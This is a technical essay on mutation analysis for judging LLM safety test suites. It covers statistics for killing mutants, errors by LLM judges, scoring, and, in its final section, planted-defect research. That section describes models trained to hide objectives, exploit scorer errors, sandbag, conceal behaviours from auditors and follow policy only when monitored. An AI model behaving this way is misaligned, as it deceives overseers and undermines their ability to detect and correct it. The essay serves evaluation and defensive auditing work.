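The correction also breaks monotonicity, because adding prompts to a suite can stop it from killing a mutant. In a suite of ten prompts, 8 failures out of 20 meet the corrected threshold. If a mutant fails one prompt 9 times, the ten-prompt suite kills it, but the same suite enlarged to 300 prompts doesn't. Raising τ instead causes the same problem, because τ would have to rise as the suite grew. With 300 prompts and a 2 percent false-alarm rate, an exact copy produces six false killing inputs on average, so τ would have to be about 11 to keep false kills below 5 percent.

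A tester can mostly avoid this problem by rerunning only the prompts that look like killing inputs after the first 20 runs. The tester runs each of these prompts 20 more times on both systems and ignores the earlier answers. If there are seven such prompts, the correction divides α by seven, and 8 failures out of 20 are enough when the baseline has none. The reruns require 280 answers. Fresh baseline runs are important because testers normally compare one batch of baseline answers with every mutant. If the baseline did well on a prompt in that batch by luck, every mutant looks worse on that prompt by comparison.

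The tester can also name the relevant prompts before running anything. For the mutant without the rule about children's doses, these would be the questions about children's medicines. The correction for multiple comparisons is then much milder, because it covers perhaps three prompts instead of 300.

### Pooling the answers

A defect that slightly affects many prompts may never produce a killing input. To detect it, the tester can pool all the answers and compare the share of violations. The number of answers needed from each system is approximately

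*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two violation rates, 1.96 corresponds to α = 0.05 in a two-sided test, and 0.84 to a power of 80 percent. For a rise from 1 to 5 percent, *n* is about 280. Bhardwaj uses a one-sided version, which needs about 220. A suite of 300 prompts can therefore detect this rise by running once on each system, compared with 6,000 answers a side for 20 runs of every prompt.

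Pooling can miss a defect confined to a few prompts, which the per-prompt test is good at detecting. Suppose that deleting the rule about children's doses makes the mutant fail three prompts every time, and neither system fails anything else. One run of the suite gives 3 failures in 300 answers against none, and *p* is 0.25. Twenty runs give 60 failures in 6,000 against none, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. But the failure rate rises by only one percentage point, so a tester who requires a minimum difference of two points would still count the mutant as surviving. Testing each prompt separately would identify all three. A tester who also wants to catch defects spread thinly across many prompts can apply both criteria, each with α = 0.025.

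### Verdicts with a third value

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* adds an "inconclusive" verdict for uncertain results. It computes a 95 percent confidence interval for the true pass rate, the range of values that the results make plausible, and compares it with the required rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval lies at or above the required rate, "fail" if it lies entirely below, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose an agent must pass 85 percent of the time and passes 90 percent of its runs. After 50 runs the interval extends from about 79 to 96 percent, so the verdict is inconclusive, and it is still inconclusive after 100 runs. After 200 runs the lower end is just above 85 percent, and the agent passes.

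*AgentAssay* can also stop early with a sequential test, which adds up the evidence after each run. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a pass rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent, with at most a 5 percent chance of failing a good agent and a 10 percent chance of passing a bad one. Each success then adds −0.12 to the total and each failure adds 0.69. The agent passes if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89. Five failures at the start are enough to fail the agent, while a pass takes at least 20 runs. This suits mutation analysis because badly broken mutants are common and can be detected without hundreds of runs.

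Bhardwaj defines a kill by three conditions, any one of which is enough on any one scenario:

1. The verdict on the mutant differs from the verdict on the original.
2. The pass rates differ significantly and by at least a minimum amount.
3. The distribution of outputs, or of features such as the number of steps, differs significantly.

A difference of one answer can be enough to meet the first condition. In the example above, an original with 180 passes out of 200 receives a "pass", but a mutant with 179 is "inconclusive". Because the verdicts differ, the suite counts as having killed the mutant. Bhardwaj's commentary describes the condition as a flip between pass and fail, which would be a much better rule. The third condition can count harmless changes as kills, such as an agent taking one more step to reach the same result. The technical report corrects for multiple tests when it combines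 verdicts on a whole suite, but the definition of a kill includes no such correction.

*AgentAssay* defines a mutation score but does not report one, so none of these weaknesses has been observed in data. It includes 750 trials of a "mutation analysis" configuration, but reports only their token counts, costs and response times. Every agent in the main comparison passed all its runs, so tests of the pass rate detected nothing. A comparison of behavioural features such as tool use and output length reported a change 86 percent of the time, a rate Bhardwaj calls detection power. But the description of the experiment mentions no planted defect, and without one there is no way to distinguish detections from false alarms. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with induced regressions are in preparation.

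### Errors by the LLM judge

All these calculations start from grades, and an LLM judge can be wrong. Bhardwaj treats the agent and the judge as one random process and gives the resulting pass rate as the probability that the agent is correct times the probability that the judge is correct. This product omits the bad answers that the judge passes by mistake, the error that matters most in a safety suite. If *r* is the true share of bad answers, *m* the share of bad answers that the judge misses, and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, then

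observed violation rate = *r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*

If the judge misses a fraction *m* of bad answers and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of good ones, and these rates are the same for both systems, the observed difference between baseline and mutant is the true difference multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*). These errors make real defects harder to detect but don't create false ones. If *m* is 20 percent and *f* is 5 percent, a true rise from 1 to 5 percent appears as a rise from 5.75 to 8.75 percent, and the number of answers needed from each system increases from about 280 to about 1,170.

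False kills arise when the judge's errors differ between the two systems. Suppose both systems give bad answers 1 percent of the time, but fine-tuning has made the mutant's answers curt, and the judge wrongly flags 8 percent of its good answers compared with 2 percent of the baseline's. The judge then flags about 9 percent of the mutant's answers and 3 percent of the baseline's, and with 300 answers from each system this difference will usually be statistically significant. Running the suite more times makes the false kill more likely, because the extra runs measure the same difference in the judge's errors more precisely. The same happens if someone updates the judge after it has graded the baseline but before it grades the mutant.

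Bhardwaj recommends using fixed rules instead of LLM judges where possible, and averaging several judgements otherwise. Averaging removes random errors but not a judge's consistent preference for a certain style. The tester also needs people to grade a sample of answers from both systems without knowing which system wrote each one. The sample should include answers that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones, as Moshood and colleagues did, gives no information about *m*.

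### What the suite reports and what an analyst can find

A statistical comparison can find differences that the suite would usually miss in normal use. Suppose the pharmacy has 200 prompts, fails the assistant if it gives more than ten bad answers, and runs the suite once before each release. The baseline gives a bad answer 1 percent of the time and the mutant 4 percent. An analyst who runs the suite 20 times on each system would see about 40 bad answers from the baseline and 160 from the mutant, and every statistical criterion that pools the answers would count a kill. The pharmacy would see about eight bad answers in its single run and would usually release the mutant, which exceeds ten bad answers in only 18 percent of runs.

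The analyst's comparison shows that the prompts and the grader can bring out the defect, while the 18 percent is the chance that the pharmacy would notice it. The pharmacy can estimate that chance directly by running the suite many times on the mutant and counting how often the suite fails. If the comparison detects the defect but the suite rarely fails, this suggests that the weak part of the suite is the threshold or the number of runs, since the prompts evidently can bring out the defect. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's K-Struct and K-Outcome are criteria of the analyst's kind, as are all the statistical criteria above except a change of verdict in *AgentAssay*.

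The analyst also has a baseline known to be free of the defect, which the pharmacy may lack. A company that stores the answers from each release and compares the next release's answers with them can routinely use a statistical criterion. If it also runs the suite as many times as the analyst, it may claim the same detection rate. But if the rule about children's doses was missing from the first release, the stored answers contain the same defect, and only the pass mark can reveal it.

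## Computing the mutation score and using the missed defects

Once the tester knows which mutants the suite kills, calculating the mutation score takes a simple division. Deciding which mutants belong in the denominator is harder, and that decision can double the score.

### Two scores from one run

The documented run of *muteval* had 21 scored mutants, and the suite killed seven. Three more gave different answers from the baseline, but the suite passed them anyway. The other 11 were inert. If *K* is the number of mutants killed, *S* the number of survivors with changed answers and *I* the number of inert mutants, the tool's two scores are:

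mutation score = *K* ÷ (*K* + *S* + *I*) = 7 ÷ 21 = 33 percent

effective score = *K* ÷ (*K* + *S*) = 7 ÷ 10 = 70 percent

The 95 percent confidence intervals are 17 to 55 percent and 40 to 89 percent. They are wide because there are few mutants, and probably still too narrow because the calculation treats the mutants as independent. At least two of the three survivors with changed answers come from edits to the same instruction, and one new test might kill both.

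Leaving out inert mutants can hide gaps in the suite. They are left out because no grader can notice a defect that changes nothing, but the answers may be unchanged only because no test touched the deleted rule. Suppose the pharmacy makes six mutants by deleting each of its six rules in turn, and its suite consists of one question about a child's ibuprofen dose. The suite kills the first mutant and the other five are inert. The effective score is 1 ÷ 1, or 100 percent, even though the suite tests only one of the six rules.

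The effective score can rise when the pharmacy removes a test. Suppose the suite also includes an order for fifty packs of paracetamol, but the grader passes any polite answer. The mutant without the two-pack limit now accepts the order, the grader passes its reply, and the effective score falls to 50 percent. If the pharmacy then deletes the paracetamol prompt, that mutant becomes inert and the score returns to 100 percent.

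Software testers disagree on the same point. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), Stryker, a mutation tool for ordinary code, includes mutants in the denominator by default, even if no test reaches them. A guide for programmers, *What is Mutation Testing and Why Does it Matter?*, leaves them out because they reveal nothing about the quality of the tests. That is reasonable for judging the tests a suite already has, but with a safety suite the missing tests are usually the greater worry. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), which evaluates unit tests written by language models, uses two scores, only one of which falls when a test never reaches something it should check.

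If an inert mutant misbehaves on a request aimed at the altered rule and the baseline does not, the mutant counts as a survivor and belongs in the denominator. If four of the 11 inert mutants in the documented run did this, the score would be 7 ÷ 14, or 50 percent.

Failed runs also need a rule. Stryker counts a timeout as a kill, which makes sense for code because a mutation can create an endless loop. With a hosted model, a timeout more likely means the server is busy, so the tester should repeat the run. *muteval* treats an unreadable reply from an LLM judge as an error, and by default it gives no score if too many mutants produce errors.

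### Equivalent, trivial and redundant mutants

Wang and colleagues remove only invalid and duplicate mutants before computing a score, because they consider equivalent mutants rare. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, however, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) report that 137 of the 381 mutants they checked by hand were equivalent. They had asked a language model to write faulty versions of Meta's Android code, but in most of the 137 it had only added a comment, sometimes describing a bug that the code did not contain.

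They then asked the same model whether each mutant would always behave like the original. Counting "unsure" as "equivalent", the model was right about 79 percent of the mutants it flagged as equivalent, but it flagged only 47 percent of those that were. When they first discarded identical code and stripped out added comments, the two figures rose to 95 and 96 percent. Foster and colleagues attribute the result to the mutants, most of which were either obviously faulty or obviously harmless, rather than to the model's skill at judging equivalence.

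A language model could compare two system prompts in a similar way and recognise that "no more than two packs" and "two packs at most" set the same limit. It could not tell from the text whether the assistant would recommend emergency help without the overdose rule, because that depends on the assistant's training. Mistakes are also more serious in scoring than in Meta's use. If Meta's filter wrongly discards a mutant, the company loses a possible test, but wrongly discarding a surviving mutant during scoring makes the suite look better than it is.

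*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) filters mutants by running them. The paper studies agents that learn by trial and error, such as a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. It discards a mutant as likely equivalent if the situations the agent met in training can't distinguish the mutant from the original. It also discards a mutant as trivial if it fails, on average, in more than 90 percent of the training situations that the original handles, because such mutants raise every suite's score without distinguishing good suites from bad ones.

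For a language model, the reference set used to measure a weakened fine-tune could replace the training situations, but the 90 percent rule needs adapting for system prompts. A mutant without the rule about children's doses will behave normally on nearly every request in a broad reference set, yet almost any question about a child's medicine might kill it. The tester should therefore calculate the failure rate only over requests that concern the altered rule.

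Redundant mutants differ from the original but not from one another, so the same tests kill them. If one mutation operator deletes a line and another deletes the only sentence on that line, a suite with no test for the deleted rule misses two mutants because of one gap. A related distortion is that the pooled score depends heavily on how many mutants each operator produces, and averaging by operator limits this. Suppose a suite kills all six mutants with deleted rules but not the single mutant with a changed number. The pooled score is 6 ÷ 7, or 86 percent. Thomas and colleagues would average within each operator first, which gives 100 percent for deletion and 0 for changed numbers, or 50 percent overall.

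### Severity and pass marks

An unweighted score is the same whether the suite misses a deleted style rule or a deleted overdose rule. A weighted score divides the total weight of the killed mutants by the total weight of all eligible ones. Suppose the pharmacy's suite kills five of the six mutants with a deleted rule and misses the one without the overdose rule. Its unweighted score is 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent. If the missed mutant has a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of 1 each, its weighted score is 5 ÷ 10, or 50 percent.

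The weights are judgements, and a tester who sets them after seeing the survivors can get almost any result. Listing the mutants that the suite must kill, whatever its overall score, is simpler. *muteval* has a setting like this that fails the build if any high-severity mutant survives. All three survivors with changed answers in its documented run are rated high-severity.

The example command in *muteval*'s documentation sets a pass mark of 75 percent, while *llm-mutation* recommends 80. Both figures are conventions, because a score depends on the mutants as much as on the suite. Thomas and colleagues compared a deliberately weak test generator with a strong one on the spacecraft task. For one of the two training methods they tried, the weak tests scored 100 percent and the strong tests 82 percent with an earlier tool called RLMutation, but 31 and 77 percent with μPRL's mutants. A pass mark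 of 80 percent would have accepted both sets of tests with RLMutation and neither with μPRL. The two tools also use different kill criteria, which is another reason not to apply one tool's pass mark to the other.

Even how a study treats equivalent mutants can change its score. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* removes no mutants as equivalent, but notes that comparable studies of software that controls physical equipment remove 17 to 22 percent of all mutants for this reason. A deployer can still usefully compare this month's score with last month's if the mutants, the model and the kill criterion stay the same.

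### Comparing two suites

To compare two suites, the tester should run both on the same saved mutants, because a reworded prompt or a newly trained fine-tune may be easier to detect than the one it replaces. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* also counts the mutants that only one of two suites kills. In one of its comparisons, the second suite killed every mutant that the first did, so running both killed no more mutants than running the second alone.

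The suites should also use the same number of model calls. For example, 50 prompts with 20 repeats and 200 prompts with five repeats both need 1,000 answers per mutant. An earlier study of ordinary software found a strong link between the number of tests and the mutation score, but *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found almost none among suites written by language models, with a correlation of about 0.03. However, the earlier study drew samples of chosen sizes from one pool of tests, while the 2026 study compared suites that already differed in size. A larger suite may add little if its tests repeat one another, but using the same number of calls at least removes size as an explanation for different scores.

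The invented results below show why one total is not enough.

| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted rules killed | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Changed numbers killed | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Loosened tool permissions killed | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Weakened fine-tunes killed | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 16 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Harmless rewordings failed | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Both suites score 64 percent, but suite A is much better at detecting weakened refusals and suite B at detecting loosened permissions. Suite B also raises false alarms on four of the ten assistants whose prompts the tester reworded without changing their meaning. Some of its 16 kills are probably reactions to wording too, so the tester should read the answers that led to them. A suite that failed every altered assistant would kill all 25 mutants but be useless, so the tester should report false alarms alongside the score.

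### Separability as an alternative

Planting defects is not the only way to evaluate a safety benchmark. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, test whether a benchmark can tell existing models apart. They run it on several models, calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of prompts that lead each model to a harmful answer, and compare every pair:

separability = pairs of models whose intervals do not overlap ÷ all pairs

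Their main experiment uses ten models, which make 45 pairs. HarmBench, an established collection of harmful requests, separated 34 of the pairs, or 76 percent, although its requests succeeded only 18 percent of the time. Choosing the prompts that had defeated the most models during development raised the success rate to 82 percent but separated only 32 pairs. A prompt that defeats every model can't distinguish between them. Choosing prompts more evenly across types of harm gave a success rate of 73 percent and separated 38 pairs.

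The main advantage of separability is that it uses real differences between models, so nobody has to ask whether a planted defect is realistic. But existing models differ in many ways, and nobody knows in advance which of two is safer. A grader that mistakes short refusals for compliance could separate a terse model from a talkative one even if both were equally safe. With a mutant, the tester knows what changed and can check that the change made the system worse. Separability also can't show whether the pharmacy's suite would detect a missing rule about paracetamol, since none of the existing models has that rule. It works well for public benchmarks that compare models, but a deployer who wants to know when one assistant gets worse is better off with mutation analysis.

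### Turning survivors into tests

Testers can also use a surviving mutant to write a new test. *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) automated this for two neural networks, one that reads handwritten digits and one that estimates where a person is looking. For digits, the tool starts with images that the baseline reads correctly and slightly alters the digits' shapes. It keeps an altered image if the baseline still reads it correctly but at least one copy of the mutant misreads it, and it gives priority to images unlike those it has already kept.

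Adding about 19 new images per mutant raised the average score on the targeted mutants from 2 to 89 percent for digits. For gaze direction, adding about 517 per mutant raised it from 29 to 68 percent. The low starting scores exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers had deliberately weakened the original test sets, which already scored 100 and 92.5 percent. For gaze direction, searching with one copy of each mutant instead of five raised the score only to 40 percent. A single copy may have quirks that come from chance in its training rather than from the defect.

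Meta's system applies a similar loop to ordinary code, with a language model in place of the search:

1. Engineers describe a concern in plain text. In the published trial, the descriptions came from past privacy faults.
2. The model writes a faulty version of an existing piece of code with a similar bug.
3. The system keeps the mutant if it passes all existing tests and the equivalence check doesn't reject it.
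4. The model writes a new test, which the system keeps if the original code passes it consistently and the mutant fails it.
5. An engineer reviews the test.

Foster and colleagues ran this system on 10,795 classes (units of code). Existing tests missed 9,095 mutants, of which 4,660 remained after the equivalence check, and the system produced 571 new tests. Almost half of these tests ran only lines of code that the old tests already ran, so a company that measured only coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73 percent of the 191 tests they reviewed but considered only 36 percent relevant to privacy. Their acceptance shows that they found the tests worth having, but it is not evidence that the tests later caught a privacy fault.

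The pharmacy could use the same loop for its system prompt. *muteval* can propose a check for a surviving mutant and confirm that the check kills the mutant while the baseline still passes. For example, if the mutant that raises the paracetamol limit from two packs to ten survives, the tester can repeatedly send an order for five packs to both the baseline and the mutant. A person also has to confirm that the baseline's answer is the one the pharmacy wants, because otherwise the new test could require an existing mistake.

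Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, look for gaps more directly by showing a language model a short program and its tests and asking for a bug that the tests will miss. They then run a much larger hidden set of tests to check whether the bug is real. On 164 programming problems, 88 percent of the mutants from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models, passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. The figure was 12 percent when the model could not see the tests and 4 percent for a rule-based tool.

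Another 65 of Gemini's mutants, from these problems and a second set of 378, passed the hidden tests as well. One of the researchers judged 49 of them to be real bugs that the hidden tests had missed, nine to be equivalent and seven to be ambiguous. There were few visible tests, about eight per problem in the first set, so a more thorough suite would probably be harder to evade.

A tester could give a language model the pharmacy's system prompt and test suite and ask for an edit to the prompt that the suite would miss. If the suite's only paracetamol test is an order for fifty packs, the model might raise the limit to ten packs. Such mutants help find gaps but are unsuitable for scoring, because the model designs them to survive. Comparing two suites on mutants designed to evade one of them would also favour the other.

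### Suites that catch only their own mutants

If the pharmacy writes a test for every surviving mutant, the suite's score will approach 100 percent whether or not the suite has become better at catching other defects. To find out whether it has, the tester needs mutants that weren't used to write the tests.

Holding out a random selection of mutants is not enough, because a held-out mutant may be nearly the same as one the tester has already seen. Suppose one mutant raises the paracetamol limit to ten packs and another raises it to twelve. If the tester writes the five-pack order to kill the first, it will also kill the second. Holding out a whole mutation operator is more demanding. If the tester has written tests only for deleted rules, the suite may rely on the order for fifty packs, and the mutants with changed numbers will survive.

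Riccio and colleagues ran this kind of check. For each held-out mutant, they added to the test set only the inputs their tool had generated for mutants from other mutation operators, and they excluded redundant mutants from the held-out group. The enlarged test sets killed the held-out mutants in 82 percent of runs. Results varied widely. For gaze direction, the test set killed five of the ten mutants in every run, but it killed another, which removed training data, in only one run out of ten.

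The 82 percent is encouraging, but the figure would probably be lower for a system prompt. The faults in that experiment came from poor training, and difficult images may expose many such faults at once. A question about paracetamol is unlikely to reveal a missing identity check. The experiment also did not measure how many held-out mutants the same number of other difficult images would have killed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from targeting mutants.

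Once the tester writes new tests for the held-out mutants, those mutants can no longer serve as a check, and the next round needs another mutation operator. It also helps to have different people or models write the mutants and the tests. If one model writes both, a case it overlooks, such as asking for medicine on someone else's behalf, will probably be missing from both.

### What the analysis costs

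The number of answers to generate is approximately

mutants × prompts × repeats

Running 200 prompts 20 times each on 40 mutants produces 160,000 answers, and the baseline adds 4,000. If an LLM judge grades each answer once, the analysis takes 328,000 model calls. At an assumed price of one cent for an answer and its grade, the calls cost $1,640. Weakened fine-tunes also have to be trained and hosted, and people have to check a sample of the grades.

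Testers can reduce the number of answers needed by repeating only the prompts that look like killing inputs. A first pass with one run per prompt takes 8,000 answers. If it leaves five prompts per mutant, repeating each 20 times adds 4,000 answers, plus fresh baseline runs. However, a single pass may miss a prompt on which the mutant fails only occasionally. *muteval* can cap the number of calls and store answers so that an identical analysis makes no new calls, but it doesn't reuse stored answers when the tester asks for several runs per mutant.

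Adding tests later takes less work if the tester has kept the mutants. A new prompt needs 20 runs on each of the 40 mutants and on the baseline, or 820 answers in total. The stored results for the other 200 prompts stay valid until the model, the system prompt or the grader changes.

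## What planted-defect experiments show about safety evaluations

AI safety researchers have planted defects in language models to test whether an audit can uncover harmful behaviour that a model conceals. They had few real cases to practise on, so they trained models to behave this way. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. In a typical experiment, an auditor examines a model organism without knowing what is wrong with it, and the researchers record how often the auditor finds out. This is mutation analysis under another name, with the model organism as the mutant and the audit as the test suite.

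An audit's success rate can't be converted into a mutation score, because audits differ from test suites in two ways. A suite sends the same prompts to every mutant, while an auditor chooses each question after reading the last answer, which should make an audit more sensitive. But the auditor's task is also harder, because a suite only has to show that a mutant does worse than the baseline to kill it, while an auditor usually has to say what the behaviour is without a baseline to look at. Suppose someone has trained the pharmacy's assistant to steer customers towards one manufacturer's painkillers. An auditor who notices something odd about its recommendations but reports "excessive caution" has failed, although the same answers might be enough for a suite to kill the mutant.

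### Auditing games

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game in which human teams examined a model with a hidden objective. According to Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted the objective by training the model on invented documents and then rewarding it with a compromised scoring model. The model learned to pursue high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring, and further training taught it to conceal this. Three of the four teams identified the objective. With so few teams, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 30 to 95 percent.

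Another game that year, by Taylor, Black and colleagues, used models that deliberately underperformed. Auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify them.

Auditing games need skilled people, and nobody can play the same game twice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the auditor instead, which makes it possible to repeat each audit many times and compare the auditor's tools.

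### The design of AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 model organisms based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only with a particular subject or user. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy, one invents references when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and one gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

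Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways:

- **Transcripts.** They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour.
- **Documents.** They fine-tuned it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. A system prompt then told the model that it was PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers collected these confessions and had another model rewrite them so that they revealed nothing. The simpler form of training against confession used the rewritten answers as examples to imitate. The stronger form, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples to avoid. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession,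 there were 56 models in total.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could set system prompts and hold conversations with the target. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to list ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if an LLM judge decided that any of them matched. Each model had 16 runs, so every success rate below comes from about 900 runs.

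| Tool given to the investigator in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri's default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, in batches | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, in batches | 58.0% |

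In the batch versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results. When the investigator had to write each input itself, the same three techniques succeeded about 35 percent of the time, no better than chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation one input at a time, the investigator never used it. Much of the advantage therefore came from trying many different inputs, which a fixed suite can also do.

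### Why Petri's transcripts did not help

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is the part of the experiment that most resembles a general-purpose test suite. In this open-source tool, one model expands short written scenarios into long conversations with the model under test. Its developers tried it on 14 leading models with 111 scenarios and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 default scenarios three times on each of their models. They let the investigator read the 50 conversations that a judge rated most concerning or bizarre.

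The transcripts helped the investigator with some behaviours and hindered it with others. For the models that agree with users' mistakes, it succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts and 17 without them. For the models that withhold help to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without them. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

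The 30.9 percent therefore depends both on which behaviours Petri's conversations exposed and on how the investigator interpreted them. One model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and the summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy. A suite that compared the tone of the tenth answer with the baseline's could have killed that mutant without having to name the behaviour.

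The scenarios were also poorly suited to detecting flattery or invented references, since many of them offer the model a chance to commit serious sabotage. The result applies to the first version of the tool, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably also make better use of the evidence.

To develop their tools without running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues used a measure closer to a mutation score. They ran each tool on fixed inputs, then told a judge the planted behaviour and asked whether each output was strong evidence of it. They counted a tool as successful on a model if at least 10 percent of its outputs for that model were strong evidence. Tools that did well on these tests did not always help the investigator, because recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour from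 the evidence.

### The same behaviour, planted differently

Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained on documents and given the simpler training against confession. On models trained on transcripts and given the stronger training against confession, it succeeded in 22.2 percent. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a conclusion about how well audits work would depend heavily on which group was tested.

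The results for the best tool suggest that its success depended much more on the planting method than on the training against confession. Continuing plain text in batches succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on document-trained models with the simpler training and 82.6 percent with the stronger training. Since the average over all four groups was 58.0 percent, the two transcript-trained groups must have averaged only about 31 percent.

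The likely reason is that a model fine-tuned on documents about its own faults tends to write more such documents when given plain text to continue. The tool recovers traces of the training data, and a real fault with another origin might leave no such traces. The same may be true of the model that is always positive towards Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely identified this behaviour through chat. When it had the model write the user's messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, as users in the training data had. From these claims, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

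The planting method mattered less when the investigator used ordinary chat. Among models with the simpler training against confession, the investigator succeeded in 40 percent of runs on document-trained models and about 34 percent of runs on transcript-trained ones. A safety suite normally works through chat, so it may be less sensitive to the planting method than the best audit tools are. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test a fixed suite, and the gap could be larger for some behaviours than for others.

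A tester can guard against this by planting the same defect in several ways and reporting each result separately. The pharmacy's assistant might give careless advice about children's medicines because someone deleted a rule, fine-tuned it on careless transcripts, or put a wrong document in its knowledge base.

### Bloom and quirks in the system prompt

A safety suite usually looks for behaviours that somebody has already named. With Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, for example, a researcher describes a behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025).

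To validate Bloom, Anthropic compared its ordinary Claude models with versions whose system prompts gave them a deliberate quirk. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of ten quirks, according to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results. The exception was self-promotion, which people reading the transcripts found about as often in the ordinary model as in the altered one.

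That quirk was effectively an inert mutant, so missing it is weak evidence against Bloom. But a check limited to the quirks Bloom missed can only improve its record. It is better to confirm that every altered model differs from the baseline before running the comparison.

Rubinlake reports that, to validate the grader, Anthropic compared 11 judge models with human labels on 40 transcripts, and that Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the labels. The sample was small and covered several behaviours, so the judge might still be unreliable on any one behaviour.

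Bloom's nine out of ten is far higher than AuditBench's 35.5 percent, but Bloom had the easier task. The researcher specified which behaviour to look for and provided an unaltered model for comparison. The quirks also came from instructions in the system prompt, so they may have been more obvious than behaviours planted by fine-tuning. For the pharmacy, Bloom's result is more relevant to whether tests aimed at a known rule will detect that the rule is missing, while AuditBench's is more relevant to faults that nobody thought of.

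### Ordinary safety benchmarks

Unlike the two experiments above, *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) used the fixed benchmarks that developers commonly run before a release. The planted defect was a tendency to follow a company's policy when someone is monitoring the conversation, and otherwise to ignore it to be more helpful to the customer. The researchers planted it in three open models, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.8-27B, by fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for following the policy.

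They tested each model before any changes, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. They also tested a control that had received only a small part of the fine-tuning, again before and after reinforcement learning. For every benchmark, they compared the altered model with the baseline item by item and counted a difference only if it was more than three standard errors from zero:

*z* = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √*n*)

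where *n* is the number of items and |*z*| has to reach 3. A strict rule makes sense when there are many comparisons. The paper counts thirteen benchmarks and reports results for eight by name. Eight benchmarks, three base models and four altered versions of each make 96 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about four differences of two standard errors among them, but only about 0.3 of three.

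| Benchmark | What it measures | Differences from the baseline that met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Compliance with harmful requests | Kimi complied more after fine-tuning |
| XSTest | Refusal of unsafe requests, and needless refusal of safe ones | Qwen3.5 refused fewer unsafe requests at both stages |
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | None |
| Sycophancy | Telling users what they want to hear | None |
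| SAD-mini | Knowledge of its own situation | Kimi and Qwen3.8 scored lower after fine-tuning |
| InstrumentalEval | Self-preservation and similar goals | Kimi showed more after fine-tuning |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | Kimi was less honest after reinforcement learning |
| Agentic misalignment | Harmful acts in simulated workplaces | None |

The control never differed from the baseline. Reinforcement learning reversed most of the Kimi model organism's differences from the baseline. Afterward, none of the first four benchmarks, which developers run by default, distinguished the two. Only the drop in honesty remained, and it had grown from *z* = −2.8, just short of the threshold for counting as a difference, to −3.6.

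The largest difference, *z* = −7.8 for Kimi on SAD-mini, is a side effect of the planting method. The fine-tuning documents replaced real facts about Kimi's deployment with fictional ones, so Kimi gave wrong answers to questions about its situation.

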